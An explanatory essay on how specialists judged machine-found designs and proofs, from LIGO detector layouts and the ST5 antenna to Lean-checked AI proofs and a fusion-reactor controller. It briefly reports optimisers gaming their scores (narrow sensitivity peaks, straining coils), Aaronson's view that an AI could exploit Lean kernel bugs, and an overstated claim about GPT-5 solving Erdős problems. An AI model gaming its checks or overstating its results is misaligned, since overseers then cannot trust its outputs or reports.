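Rana Adhikari of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), a colleague of Krenn's, had much the same reaction to a design for a gravitational-wave detector. In the mid-2000s he led the team that optimised the detectors of LIGO, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory. LIGO has two detectors in the United States, each shaped like an L with arms four kilometres long. Laser light bounces along both arms. A passing gravitational wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton, and the recombined light shows the difference. After LIGO's first detection in 2015, Adhikari wanted to know whether a program could find a better layout.

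*Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) describes a program called Urania. Even ten mirrors and beam splitters can be arranged in more than 100 million layouts, too many to optimise one at a time. Urania instead works on a large grid in which every cell contains a beam splitter surrounded by mirrors. Making a mirror completely transparent has the same effect as removing it, so Urania can change the layout just by adjusting numbers. The biggest grid has 463 adjustable parameters. The search took about 1.5 million processor-hours.

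The researchers compared Urania's designs with LIGO Voyager, a planned next-generation design. They first re-tuned Voyager for each range of frequencies, so that a design couldn't outperform it merely by using better settings for the same layout. Urania found about 50 layouts that outperformed the re-tuned Voyager in the simulator (the paper gives both 50 and 59).

#### From a mess to an explanation

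Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that the first outputs were "really not comprehensible by people". The designs had no symmetry, and no person would have produced them. The team simplified them by changing one component at a time. If making a mirror fully transparent or fully reflective hardly affected the sensitivity, they kept the change. They also removed unnecessary distances between components, replaced some groups of mirrors with single ones, and then optimised what was left.

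The simplified layouts still looked wrong. Adhikari says that if his students had brought him one, he would have called it ridiculous. It took months to work out that the program had added a three-kilometre ring in which the light circulates after leaving the main interferometer and before reaching the detector.

The ring helps with a trade-off in quantum noise. Photons arrive at random, which blurs the measurement, and they also push the mirrors around. A more powerful laser reduces the blur but pushes the mirrors around more. Both kinds of noise come partly from the same fluctuations in the light, so a suitable filter can partly cancel them. Krenn and colleagues identify the ring as such a filter, similar to a scheme that theorists had already proposed. According to Quanta Magazine, Russian physicists had worked out the principles decades earlier, but nobody had pursued them experimentally.

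Adhikari's team understood this design partly because the theory behind it already existed, as it did for MELVIN's design. Progress is slower where no such theory exists. The paper explains three designs in detail, but the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events* reports that many of the program's tricks are still "completely alien" to the researchers.

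Making a design easier to understand can also reduce its performance. The design for studying what happens after two neutron stars merge was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as the re-tuned Voyager. It could therefore detect events 4.1 times as far away, and because the volume surveyed grows with the cube of the distance, it might record nearly 69 times as many. But the researchers deliberately gave up a factor of two in sensitivity to get a version simple enough to explain, which surveys only about an eighth of the volume covered by the more sensitive design.

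#### What has been built

All of these gains come from calculations, as does Adhikari's estimate that LIGO would have been 10 to 15% more sensitive from the start if the idea had been available during construction. His estimate isn't directly comparable to the paper's much larger factors, because he was imagining an improvement to LIGO as it was built, while the paper compares new layouts with Voyager in chosen frequency ranges, mainly on quantum noise.

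As of late 2026 nobody appears to have built any of Urania's designs, even as a small prototype. The design and location of the next generation of detectors are still under discussion, according to Lanchares, Mornas and colleagues (2026) in *Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks*, who demonstrate their own machine-learning method on fictional detectors. Physicists have tested one unusual L-shaped layout on a tabletop. The measurements in *DC response of an interferometer topology with an L-shaped cavity* (2026) agree well with the model, and a larger prototype is under construction at Beijing Normal University. People proposed that layout, so its success is little evidence that Urania's designs would work, but Urania's designs would presumably have to go through similar stages.

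A high score in the simulator doesn't guarantee that a design would work in practice. When the team scored designs at too few frequencies, Urania placed very narrow peaks of sensitivity exactly at those frequencies, which would be useless in a real detector. Scoring at 100 frequencies prevented this. The simplified designs also had unacceptably high thermal noise, caused by the jiggling of molecules in the mirror coatings. The team reduced this noise by raising the minimum length of the light paths from ten centimetres to five metres. Longer cavities allow wider beams, which average out more of the jiggling.

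Other problems are still open. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design* lists several effects that the program's score leaves out, including ground vibration, noise from the mirrors' suspension and the difficulty of keeping everything aligned, and says that adding them may change which layouts are best. Some beam splitters would need reflectivities accurate to about 0.1%. The page also lists laser noise as missing and thermal noise as included, whereas the paper includes laser noise in the main comparison and handles thermal noise separately. An engineer would want this discrepancy resolved before deciding whether to fund a prototype.

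### The ST5 antenna

NASA engineers have sent a strange-looking antenna design into space. The three small satellites of the Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission studied Earth's magnetic field in 2006. Each needed an antenna that received at about 7.2 gigahertz, transmitted at about 8.5, weighed under 165 grams and fitted into a cylinder roughly 15 centimetres wide and high. Between 40 and 80 degrees from the antenna's axis, all the way around it, the signal had to be at least as strong as that of an ideal antenna radiating equally in all directions. The specification allowed the antenna to reflect no more than about 0.8% of its power back into the electronics when transmitting, and 4% when receiving.

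The mission's contractor designed a conventional antenna, a quadrifilar helix, in which four wires wind around a common axis. Gregory Hornby, Jason Lohn and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center used evolutionary algorithms instead. Their programs varied the lengths and angles of wire segments and scored each shape in a standard antenna simulator. To save time, the researchers treated the metal plate under the antenna as infinitely large. The winning shapes looked like badly bent paper clips.

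Hornby's team built the best designs and measured them, which accounted for the simulator's simplified plate and its other errors. On a mock-up of the satellite, two helical antennas together had an efficiency of 38%. Replacing one with an evolved antenna raised this to 80%, and replacing both raised it to 93%. The evolved design also needed no separate circuit to feed the wires at different phases, and it took about three person-months to develop, compared with five for the helix.

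Then the mission's orbit changed. The satellites would fly much closer to Earth, so they also needed some signal straight along the antenna's axis, about a third as strong as the ideal antenna's. The first evolved antennas had four identical arms at right angles, and signals from opposite arms cancel along the axis. The team changed the score, switched to a single arm and ran the search again. They also ruled out branching wires, which the engineers had found hard to make accurately when they tried to build them. The original objective had not accounted for this difficulty.

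They had new prototypes within a month. One design passed its tests and flew on all three satellites, which launched on March 22, 2006. It was the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

The ST5 case is weaker evidence than Krenn's that experts change their minds. The published accounts mostly cover requirements and measurements, and contain little about whether antenna engineers objected or what persuaded them. The case does show that engineers can approve an odd design for an important job without a theory of why each bend is where it is. They had a specification that covered what the satellite needed, and a prototype was cheap enough to build and measure before anyone had to rely on the design.

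### Wireless chips that look like QR codes

Radio-frequency chips, which send and receive signals in phones, car radars and satellite links, are a similar case. Designing them is still a craft that takes years to learn. An engineer usually starts with a familiar template, such as a coil or a pair of coupled lines, and adjusts its dimensions. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University uses programs that start without templates. Toohey (2026) compares the resulting layouts to QR codes in *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*.

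The resemblance arises because the program divides an area of the chip into small squares, each of which either has metal or doesn't. Searching through huge numbers of patterns with full electromagnetic simulations would be too slow, so the group trained a neural network to predict the simulation's result. The program then spends minutes searching for a pattern whose predicted behaviour matches what the engineer asked for.

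The neural network is another source of error, because a search that tries many patterns will tend to find those whose performance the network overestimates, just as Urania found the gaps between frequencies. The engineers therefore run promising patterns through the full simulator and then test real chips. In work published in 2024, Sengupta's group fabricated and measured passive structures, which guide signals without amplifying them, and complete amplifiers that work over a wide band at tens of gigahertz.

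Some of the generated layouts don't work, and Sengupta's group says engineers still have to correct the program's mistakes. The successful chips are a selected sample, because nobody pays to fabricate a pattern that has already failed in simulation, but they do show that a layout without a recognisable template can work in silicon. Sengupta has said that people can't really understand the shapes, so engineers who use them rely on simulations and measurements.

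### Designs that engineers can read

In May 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to propose changes to computer programs and automatic tests to score them. Engineers also describe circuits in code, so Google applied AlphaEvolve to its tensor processing units, the chips it makes for running AI. AlphaEvolve proposed a rewrite that removed unnecessary bits from an already highly optimised arithmetic circuit used for multiplying matrices.

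The rewrite was short and in Verilog, a language chip designers use every day. They could see which bits it removed and check that the circuit still gave the right answers. This check can be much more complete than a measurement on an antenna, because a digital circuit's correct output is exactly defined. Google included the change in a forthcoming chip.

The practical gain was smaller than this might suggest, because software used later in the design process independently found the same saving, as DeepMind acknowledged. This is further evidence that the change was sound, but it also means the finished chip might have been much the same without AlphaEvolve. There is also no sign that the designers rejected the proposal at first. They had little reason to, since it came in a form they could check themselves.

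Krenn and Arlt have been trying to give quantum experiments the same advantage. Scientific American reports that MELVIN's results could take days or weeks to understand, while those of its successor, THESEUS, made sense almost at once because the program deletes every unnecessary line from the graph. The University of Tübingen's *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics* (2026) describes how they and their colleagues have a language model write computer code that generates the designs. The code works as a general blueprint, so a person can look for the rule behind a family of experiments instead of studying each one separately. The code can still contain a wrong rule. Physics World reported in April 2026 that the model doesn't check its own outputs, and researchers have to calculate separately whether each design produces the intended state.

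### When a test can replace an explanation

| Case | Strongest test so far | How well people understand it | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-dimensional entanglement | Laboratory experiments on the same principle | Well enough to extend by hand | A common tool for designing quantum experiments |
| Entanglement swapping | Laboratory experiment on the design itself | Well | Research |
| Gravitational-wave detectors | Simulator | Three designs in detail, many others hardly at all | None yet |
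| ST5 antenna | Flight on three satellites | Measured behaviour, not the reason for each bend | One mission |
| Wireless chips | Measurements on fabricated chips | Poorly | Research chips |
| AlphaEvolve's circuit change | Engineers' verification of the code | Fully, from the start | Included in a Google chip design |

Flight is the most realistic of these tests, but it showed only that one antenna worked on one mission. A mathematical analysis of the swapping design applies to any apparatus that meets its assumptions, but it can't show whether a particular apparatus meets them. A simulator provides weaker evidence when the program also used it to score designs, because the search has had thousands of chances to exploit its errors.

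How much specialists need an explanation seems to depend on how much time and money a failed test would waste. An antenna team can build a bent wire, measure it and throw it away. LIGO took more than 20 years from the start of construction to its first detection, so physicists can't try 50 layouts and keep the best. They need to know which part of a layout produces the improvement, whether the improvement depends on something the simulator omits, and whether they could add that part to an existing detector. Adhikari's months of analysis took far less time and money than building a detector would, although someone will eventually have to build at least a prototype.

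Explanations also help when requirements change. Hornby's team had to rerun its search after the orbit changed, which was acceptable because it took less than a month. Once Krenn's group understood what MELVIN had done, they could design new experiments without running the program.

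## Case reports from mathematics: proofs and answers that were doubted

In principle, anyone who can follow a mathematical proof can check it without building anything. Checking becomes difficult when the proof is too long for anyone to follow, and computers were producing such proofs decades before they could supply the ideas behind them.

### The four-colour theorem

In 1852 Francis Guthrie noticed that four colours seemed to be enough to colour any map so that regions sharing a border differ. Most mathematicians came to believe this. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, but Percy Heawood found a mistake in it eleven years later. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved the theorem, using a computer for part of the work.

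Appel and Haken assumed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest such map. They compiled a list of more than 1,800 small arrangements of regions and showed that this map would have to contain at least one of them. They also showed that every arrangement on the list is reducible, meaning that any map containing it can be four-coloured if some smaller map can. All smaller maps can be four-coloured, because this map is the smallest exception, so this map can be too, which is a contradiction.

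The first part of the proof filled hundreds of pages, which people checked by hand. The computer handled reducibility, which took more than a thousand hours. For each arrangement, the program had to consider the possible colourings of the ring of regions around it. The largest rings had 14 regions and could be coloured in 199,291 essentially different ways, so repeating this work by hand was impractical.

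Mathematicians objected to different parts of the proof, though few thought the theorem was false. When Haken's son Armin lectured on the proof at Berkeley, the older half of the audience reportedly distrusted the computer, while the younger half distrusted the hundreds of pages of hand calculation. The hand-checked part did contain an error, which a student, Ulrich Schmidt, found in the early 1980s and Appel and Haken then repaired. Others complained that the proof didn't explain why four colours are enough, an objection that further checking could not answer.

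#### Tymoczko's argument

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko made the best-known objection in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979). Without disputing the theorem, he argued that a traditional proof convinces mathematicians because one of them can survey it, going through it step by step from start to finish. Nobody had surveyed the reducibility part, or could. Mathematicians believed it because a computer's output indicated success, and they trusted the computer because of facts about hardware and programming. Tymoczko compared this to relying on an experiment. He concluded that if mathematicians accepted the theorem, they had changed what they meant by proof.

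Tymoczko told a story about Martian mathematicians who have a genius called Simon. Simon's results are so good that the others eventually accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought "by computer" was logically the same kind of step, even if people have much better reasons to trust a computer.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need to survey a proof to recognise it as one, but that this isn't part of what makes it a proof. He thought mathematicians had gained a new way of checking proofs and that their concept of proof had stayed the same. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out in the same year that mathematicians had always relied on long calculations, and that trusting a hand calculation also means trusting someone's concentration and memory.

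These replies seem right that mathematicians relied on trust before they used computers. They help less with the practical problem that a reader can rework a doubtful page of an ordinary proof but can't easily do the same with a long computation. Later work reduced this problem. Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to read the original proof, gave up, and in the 1990s produced a new one with 633 arrangements, which still needed a computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier used a proof assistant to check every logical step, including the parts that people had done by hand.

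### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler proposed that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills π/√18 of the space, or about 74%. In this case too, experts expected the conjecture to be true. In 1998 Thomas Hales, helped by his student Samuel Ferguson, announced a proof with roughly 300 pages of text and extensive computer calculations.

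The *Annals of Mathematics* gave Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture to a panel of twelve referees. After about four years, the referees had found no fatal error. They reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but couldn't certify it, and the editor told Hales that the referees had run out of energy. The journal published the proof in 2005.

Hales responded by leading a project to write the whole argument in a language that a computer could check. The team finished in 2014, having found and corrected some errors. The formal proof took about 20 work-years and runs to about 500,000 lines, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). That was far too much effort for most proofs. Hales writes that this changed quickly in 2026, when AI systems began to do the transcription. Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines of formal proof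 of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

### What a proof assistant checks

Users of a proof assistant such as Lean write a statement and its proof in a formal language. A relatively small program called the kernel checks that each step follows by a permitted rule from the axioms, the definitions or an earlier theorem. If every step passes, the statement follows, however unreliable the author was. This makes proof assistants unusually good at validating machine-generated proofs. A specialist reading a paper by an unknown author has to guess how carefully the author worked, but the kernel checks every line in the same way.

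The proof checker Lean can't check whether a formal statement says what people meant. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. Buzzard writes this in two lines of Lean that look correct. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

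A mistake that makes a statement false is fairly harmless, because nobody will be able to prove it, but one that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous. If someone accidentally writes a theorem about whole numbers that are both greater than 5 and less than 3, a valid proof will take one line, since there are no such numbers.

Checking the statement can be a lot of work. Buzzard describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The meaning of its final statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and when he wrote, he hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them all. The statement may also be correct but cover less than readers assume. Of 290 results that OpenAI had released with Lean code in October 2026, around 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did,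 but a reader who saw "with Lean code" might easily have assumed so.

Buzzard's other questions are whether the code compiles, whether it really proves the statement in question, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel. Aaronson notes that kernel bugs have allowed proofs that 0 = 1 in the past, and he thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit Lean's remaining weaknesses. By November 20, 2026, though, none of the AI results with Lean certificates had needed a retraction, while several without them had.

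A theorem checked in Lean can also be true while the article explaining it is wrong. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The three researchers found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one.

### A counterexample that fits on three lines

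Some results can be checked without a proof assistant. The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, concerns maps that use polynomial formulas to send each point to another point. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches volume near each point. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, the map is reversible close to that point. Keller conjectured that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, polynomial formulas can reverse the whole map.

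In 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published this map in three variables, as given in *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026):

*f*₁ = (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*f*₂ = *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

*f*₃ = 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. For example, at the second point, *f*₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. A reader can work out the other values by hand in a few minutes and confirm the determinant with any algebra program, without having to trust the person or program that found the formulas.

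Specialists already had some evidence for and against the Jacobian conjecture. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (2026) cites Wang's proof of the conjecture for polynomials of degree at most 2, in any number of variables. Pinchuk had found a real map of the plane that sends different points to the same place although its Jacobian determinant is never zero. That determinant varied from point to point, so the map didn't refute the conjecture, but it was an early sign that the conjecture might be false.

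The calculation does not show how anyone might have thought of such a map. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) describes one way, starting from *f*₃, which factors as *x*(2 − 3*xy* − *x*²*z*). No component of a reversible polynomial map can factor like this, so a mathematician can start with a polynomial that does and look for two more that make the determinant constant. If the search succeeds, the result is a counterexample. This explanation came after everyone could already see that the conjecture was false.

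### The unit-distance conjecture

Specialists' expectations were much clearer for Erdős's unit-distance problem, which asks how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that for any positive number *ε*, however small, the number of pairs stays below *n*^(1 + *ε*) once *n* is large enough. His best arrangement was a square grid, where some distances recur often because some whole numbers are sums of two squares in several ways. For example, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7².

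Most mathematicians assumed Erdős was right, as Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* reports, so few spent much time looking for a better arrangement. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had found one. The new arrangement replaces the whole numbers behind the grid with more elaborate number systems of ever higher degree. For some fixed *δ* greater than zero, it gives arbitrarily large sets of *n* points with at least *n*^(1 + *δ*) unit distances.

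*An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) reports that the mathematician Will Sawin soon gave a definite exponent, 1.014114, while the best known upper bound on the exponent is still 4/3. With a million points, *n*^1.014114 is only about a fifth larger than *n*. Nobody could have noticed this effect by experimenting with drawings, so the proof was the only evidence for it.

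Specialists had some reason to be wary of OpenAI. In 2025 one of its vice presidents had announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, when it had only found existing solutions in the literature. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called that a "dramatic misrepresentation". When an OpenAI model produced a disproof of the unit distance conjecture, Bloom was one of nine mathematicians who went through the argument and published their own version. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) describes their version as shorter, somewhat simplified and somewhat more general than the model's.

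There is little sign that specialists rejected the disproof when they saw it. Gradient Flow's *An AI Math Breakthrough and the New Division of Labor* reports that several specialists said they would have accepted it in a top journal if a person had submitted it. They had been wrong about the conjecture, which is different from being wrong about the machine's argument. One of the nine, Melanie Matchett Wood, warned against generalising from this success, because AI systems often produce plausible arguments that are false.

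In this case, mathematicians accepted the result because they understood it, and machine checking came afterwards. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports a formal proof in 14,831 lines of Lean. The proof assumes two older theorems, whose formal statements its authors compared with the published ones by hand. OpenAI released a rewritten summary of the model's reasoning and a version of the proof rewritten by mathematicians, but not the model's original output. Outsiders can therefore check the theorem thoroughly but know much less about how the model found it.

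Specialists also started using the idea almost immediately. Bloom, Sawin and colleagues applied similar techniques to the sum-product conjecture, another old problem of Erdős's. Bloom told New Scientist that this surprised him because he had thought about that problem quite a bit. He added that people try harder "once you know that something might be possible". Senger had been stuck since 2021 on an attempt to lower the upper bound, which didn't use the new method, and published the unfinished work because people were suddenly interested again.

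### Results that other theorists had relied on

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was more a working assumption than a favourite conjecture. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of *n* variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts, and the best methods before 2026 took roughly 1.31ⁿ steps. Under the hypothesis, such improvements must stop at some base greater than 1. Researchers had used it to argue that many other problems are hard, which suggests that they found it plausible, though they may not have been sure of it.

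In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis by showing that the base in 3-SAT's exponential running time can be as close to 1 as anyone likes. This doesn't make 3-SAT easy, because an algorithm that took 2^√*n* steps would also refute the hypothesis, and 2^√*n* still grows faster than any polynomial. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that the result came with a Lean proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Theorists therefore didn't have to rely on the computer check alone for long, since they could compare the result with proofs that people had written for human readers.

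OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture the same month, and it was harder to follow. The conjecture implies that for a whole family of optimisation problems, even slightly improving on a standard approximation is intractable. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked towards proving it for most of her career. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the messages that Moshkovitz, his wife, sent him when she first read the paper. She found it impossible to read without AI help, wrote that much of it didn't make sense, and called the code at the centre of the construction "some alien craziness". She also complained that it cited earlier work without explaining how it got around known impossibility results.

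An ordinary referee with these complaints would probably have sent the paper back. But the proof had a Lean certificate, so Moshkovitz could call it badly written and bizarre without implying that it was false. She used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to collect statements that would normally appear together in a paper. She still suspected that there might be a more natural proof using a different code. It would be reasonable to look for one even if every line of the existing proof is correct.

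### The Riemann hypothesis

Riemann thought it "very probable" in 1859 that his hypothesis was true, and most number theorists came to agree, but they were sceptical of announced proofs. Claimed proofs appear every year and almost all are wrong, as Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*. Few people expected a real one soon. Forecasts on the site Metaculus pointed to the 2040s as recently as July, and still to 2035 just before Alpöge's announcement, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. These forecasts were about timing, so they don't show that anyone doubted the hypothesis itself.

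Alpöge released no article. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that his attempts to get readable text out of Claude, Anthropic's model, had produced more than 250,000 pages, which he considered inappropriate to post. He also said he hadn't yet mastered much of the mathematics around the argument. A submission like this would have been hopeless in 1998, since twelve referees spent four years on Hales's few hundred pages without finishing.

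The Lean code changed what specialists had to do. They did not have to check whether the hypothesis was stated correctly, because its formal statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had vetted it before the proof existed. To guard against code that was malicious or exploited a flaw in Lean, the Lean and Mathlib communities ran the checks on an exported copy of the proof that could not execute anything. Two of the checkers have themselves been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is consistent.

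Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, used Claude Code to run one of the independent checks. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) links to the scripts and to checks by other people who got the same result on their own machines, so the result does not depend only on his check, which may look circular.

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same theorem by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. Torres recounts that readers using AI models reported problems in it within about eight hours. Number theorists accepted Alpöge's proof a day after its release, when hardly anyone could read it, but they had no reason yet to accept Masullo's draft, which they could read.

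#### How specialists are absorbing the proof

Mathematicians have come to understand the announced proof in parts. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide that appeared within days, divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps. The estimate limits how far certain sums over prime numbers can rise above their expected values. The two steps show that if the hypothesis were false, those sums would exceed the limit. A specialist can now follow these two steps and trust Lean's verification of the estimate.

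Rubinstein has been writing a guide in the style of classical number theory, with the help of three AI systems. The first version had 164 pages and the second, a day later, had 265. So far the guide reduces the main estimate to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms, none of which it proves outright. It shows how much of the argument people have managed to restate in familiar language, and the unproved hypotheses don't indicate doubt about the theorem.

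On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version, written with Claude, that proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original's 17 million. Six kernels accepted it the next day. The team also made an edition of about 300,000 lines that is meant to be easier to read. The compact version is still very long, and cutting repetition isn't the same as finding the idea behind the proof, but the specialists' job looks less hopeless than it did with the original.

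Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three AI-assisted results from the same day by how well people had "digested" them. The Euler result came first and has a human-readable proof in addition to Lean code. The Navier–Stokes result came second; its general strategy was clear, but it still needed a proper write-up. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis came last. All three results had Lean proofs, so the ranking reflects differences in understanding rather than certainty.

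De Toffoli and Duede see little value in acceptance on these terms. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that people should be able to understand a proof and share it with each other. Readers of a traditional proof don't have to take anyone's word for the theorem, since they can in principle check the proof themselves. Tymoczko raised a similar objection in 1979, but Simon's followers had no way to question what Simon said, whereas anyone with a large enough computer can run several independent checkers on the Riemann proof. De Toffoli and Duede's point about insight is stronger, because checking a proof with a kernel doesn't provide any.

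Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls that mathematicians adopted David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a sequence of formal statements, each following from earlier ones, but almost never wrote proofs that way. The Riemann proof meets that definition far better than most published mathematics. Many mathematicians are now finding that they also wanted something the definition left out.

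### Answers marked wrong

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, of a kind that typically takes a world expert about a day or less. The model got 49 final answers right. Several of these were first marked wrong because they differed from human solutions that turned out to contain errors.

When a model disagrees with the answer key, the chance that the model is right depends on how accurate it usually is, as with rejected advice. Suppose that the model gets 2% of problems wrong, the key gets a hypothetical 5% wrong, and their errors are independent. The model is then right in about 70% of the cases where they disagree. If the model got half the problems wrong, it would be right in about 5% of those cases.

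Rechecking only the disagreements misses any problem where the model and the answer key make the same mistake. The corrected score can therefore be slightly too high, although two independent solutions to a long calculation will rarely go wrong in exactly the same way.

Marc Lackenby, a mathematician at Oxford, used a proof that an AI reviewer had rejected. A reviewer may be right that a proof has a gap, but the idea is still worth using if someone can close it, and a specialist may see a way to do so that the reviewer didn't consider.

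## Cases in which the experts' objection was right or is still disputed

A machine's solution can do exactly what its designers asked for and still deserve rejection. Physicists in Switzerland watched a program control the plasma in a fusion reactor, agreed that it worked, and asked the program's designers not to use the same method again.

### The fusion-reactor coils

A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel in which magnetic fields hold a plasma, an extremely hot gas of charged particles, away from the walls. If the plasma touches a wall, it loses its energy and may damage the vessel. The research tokamak at the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne has 19 control coils. Its engineers normally calculate the coil currents in advance, then correct errors during the experiment with several separate feedback controllers. Each new plasma shape requires a lot of design work.

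In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) replaced those controllers with a single neural network that reads the magnetic sensors and sets the coil voltages 10,000 times a second. They trained it in a simulator, rewarding it for keeping the plasma's position, current and outline close to target values. They specified as little as possible so that the program could find its own way of reaching those targets.

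Martin Riedmiller, who worked on the project at DeepMind, told the podcast TalkRL that the controller once kept the plasma stable for the two seconds an experiment lasts, which the Swiss physicists hadn't thought possible. But it used coils meant for a different purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. An engineer would never have used them that way, he said, and the physicists feared that the strain would eventually break something.

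The simulator calculated the plasma's shape and the currents in the conductors, so a program trained in it couldn't learn that some ways of using the coils were bad for the structure holding them.

Riedmiller says that his team simply added the constraint and the controller found another way to do the job. According to Dharna and colleagues, the team removed the auxiliary coils from the controller's options and retrained it. This prevents the controller from misusing the coils, but it also rules out harmless uses. Degrave and colleagues describe gentler methods for other limits. If a simulated coil current went too high, the training run ended with a large penalty. The power supplies also tended to get stuck when a current changed direction, so the researchers marked currents near zero as undesirable, and the controller learned to raise the voltage to get past zero.

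The physicists rejected one solution for good reason, but some of them later used the method that produced it. In the published experiments, the controllers usually kept the plasma's outline within a centimetre or two of its target. Riedmiller says that a physicist in Lausanne has since used one to produce a new plasma shape for research. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) applies the approach to an American tokamak. Routine use seems to be coming more slowly. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026), which tests a different neural controller on the Lausanne machine, still lists routine operation as future work.

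### Google's chip layouts

The Swiss physicists could say which coils worried them and why. Chip designers have argued about Google's layout program for years, partly because the two sides haven't agreed on a fair test.

A computer chip contains large blocks, many of them memories, among huge numbers of tiny logic cells. Placing the large blocks well shortens the wires and helps signals arrive on time. In June 2021, researchers at Google reported in *Nature* that a reinforcement-learning program could place them in under six hours, with results "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". Google later named the program AlphaChip.

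AlphaChip places the blocks one at a time on a grid. Finishing a layout and measuring its timing takes too long to repeat at every step of training, so the program minimises a stand-in called the proxy cost. With the weights that its critics used on advice from Google engineers, this is

*W* + 0.5*D* + 0.5*C*,

where *W* measures wire length, *D* how densely the parts are packed and *C* how congested the wiring is.

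#### The critics' tests and Google's reply

In 2022 another group at Google reported that simulated annealing did better. This old search method makes random changes to the layout and gradually accepts fewer of those that make it worse. Google declined to publish the work because an internal committee found that the experiments didn't support its conclusions. Andrew Kahng of the University of California, San Diego, had introduced the original paper in the same issue of *Nature* and urged others to replicate it. He later retracted his article. His group had tried to reproduce the method and reported in 2023 that annealing usually beat it. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, reviewed both sets of tests in *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024) and complained that the original paper left out critical steps and most of the inputs needed to check it.

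Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied that Kahng's group hadn't tested their method, AlphaChip, because the group had skipped pre-training it on other chip blocks. They compared this to judging AlphaGo by a version that had never seen a game of Go. In one of Google's own tests, a version without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one produced in six. They also objected that the critics had used 26 processes to collect experience, where Google had used 512, had stopped some training runs too early, and had tested on older types of chip.

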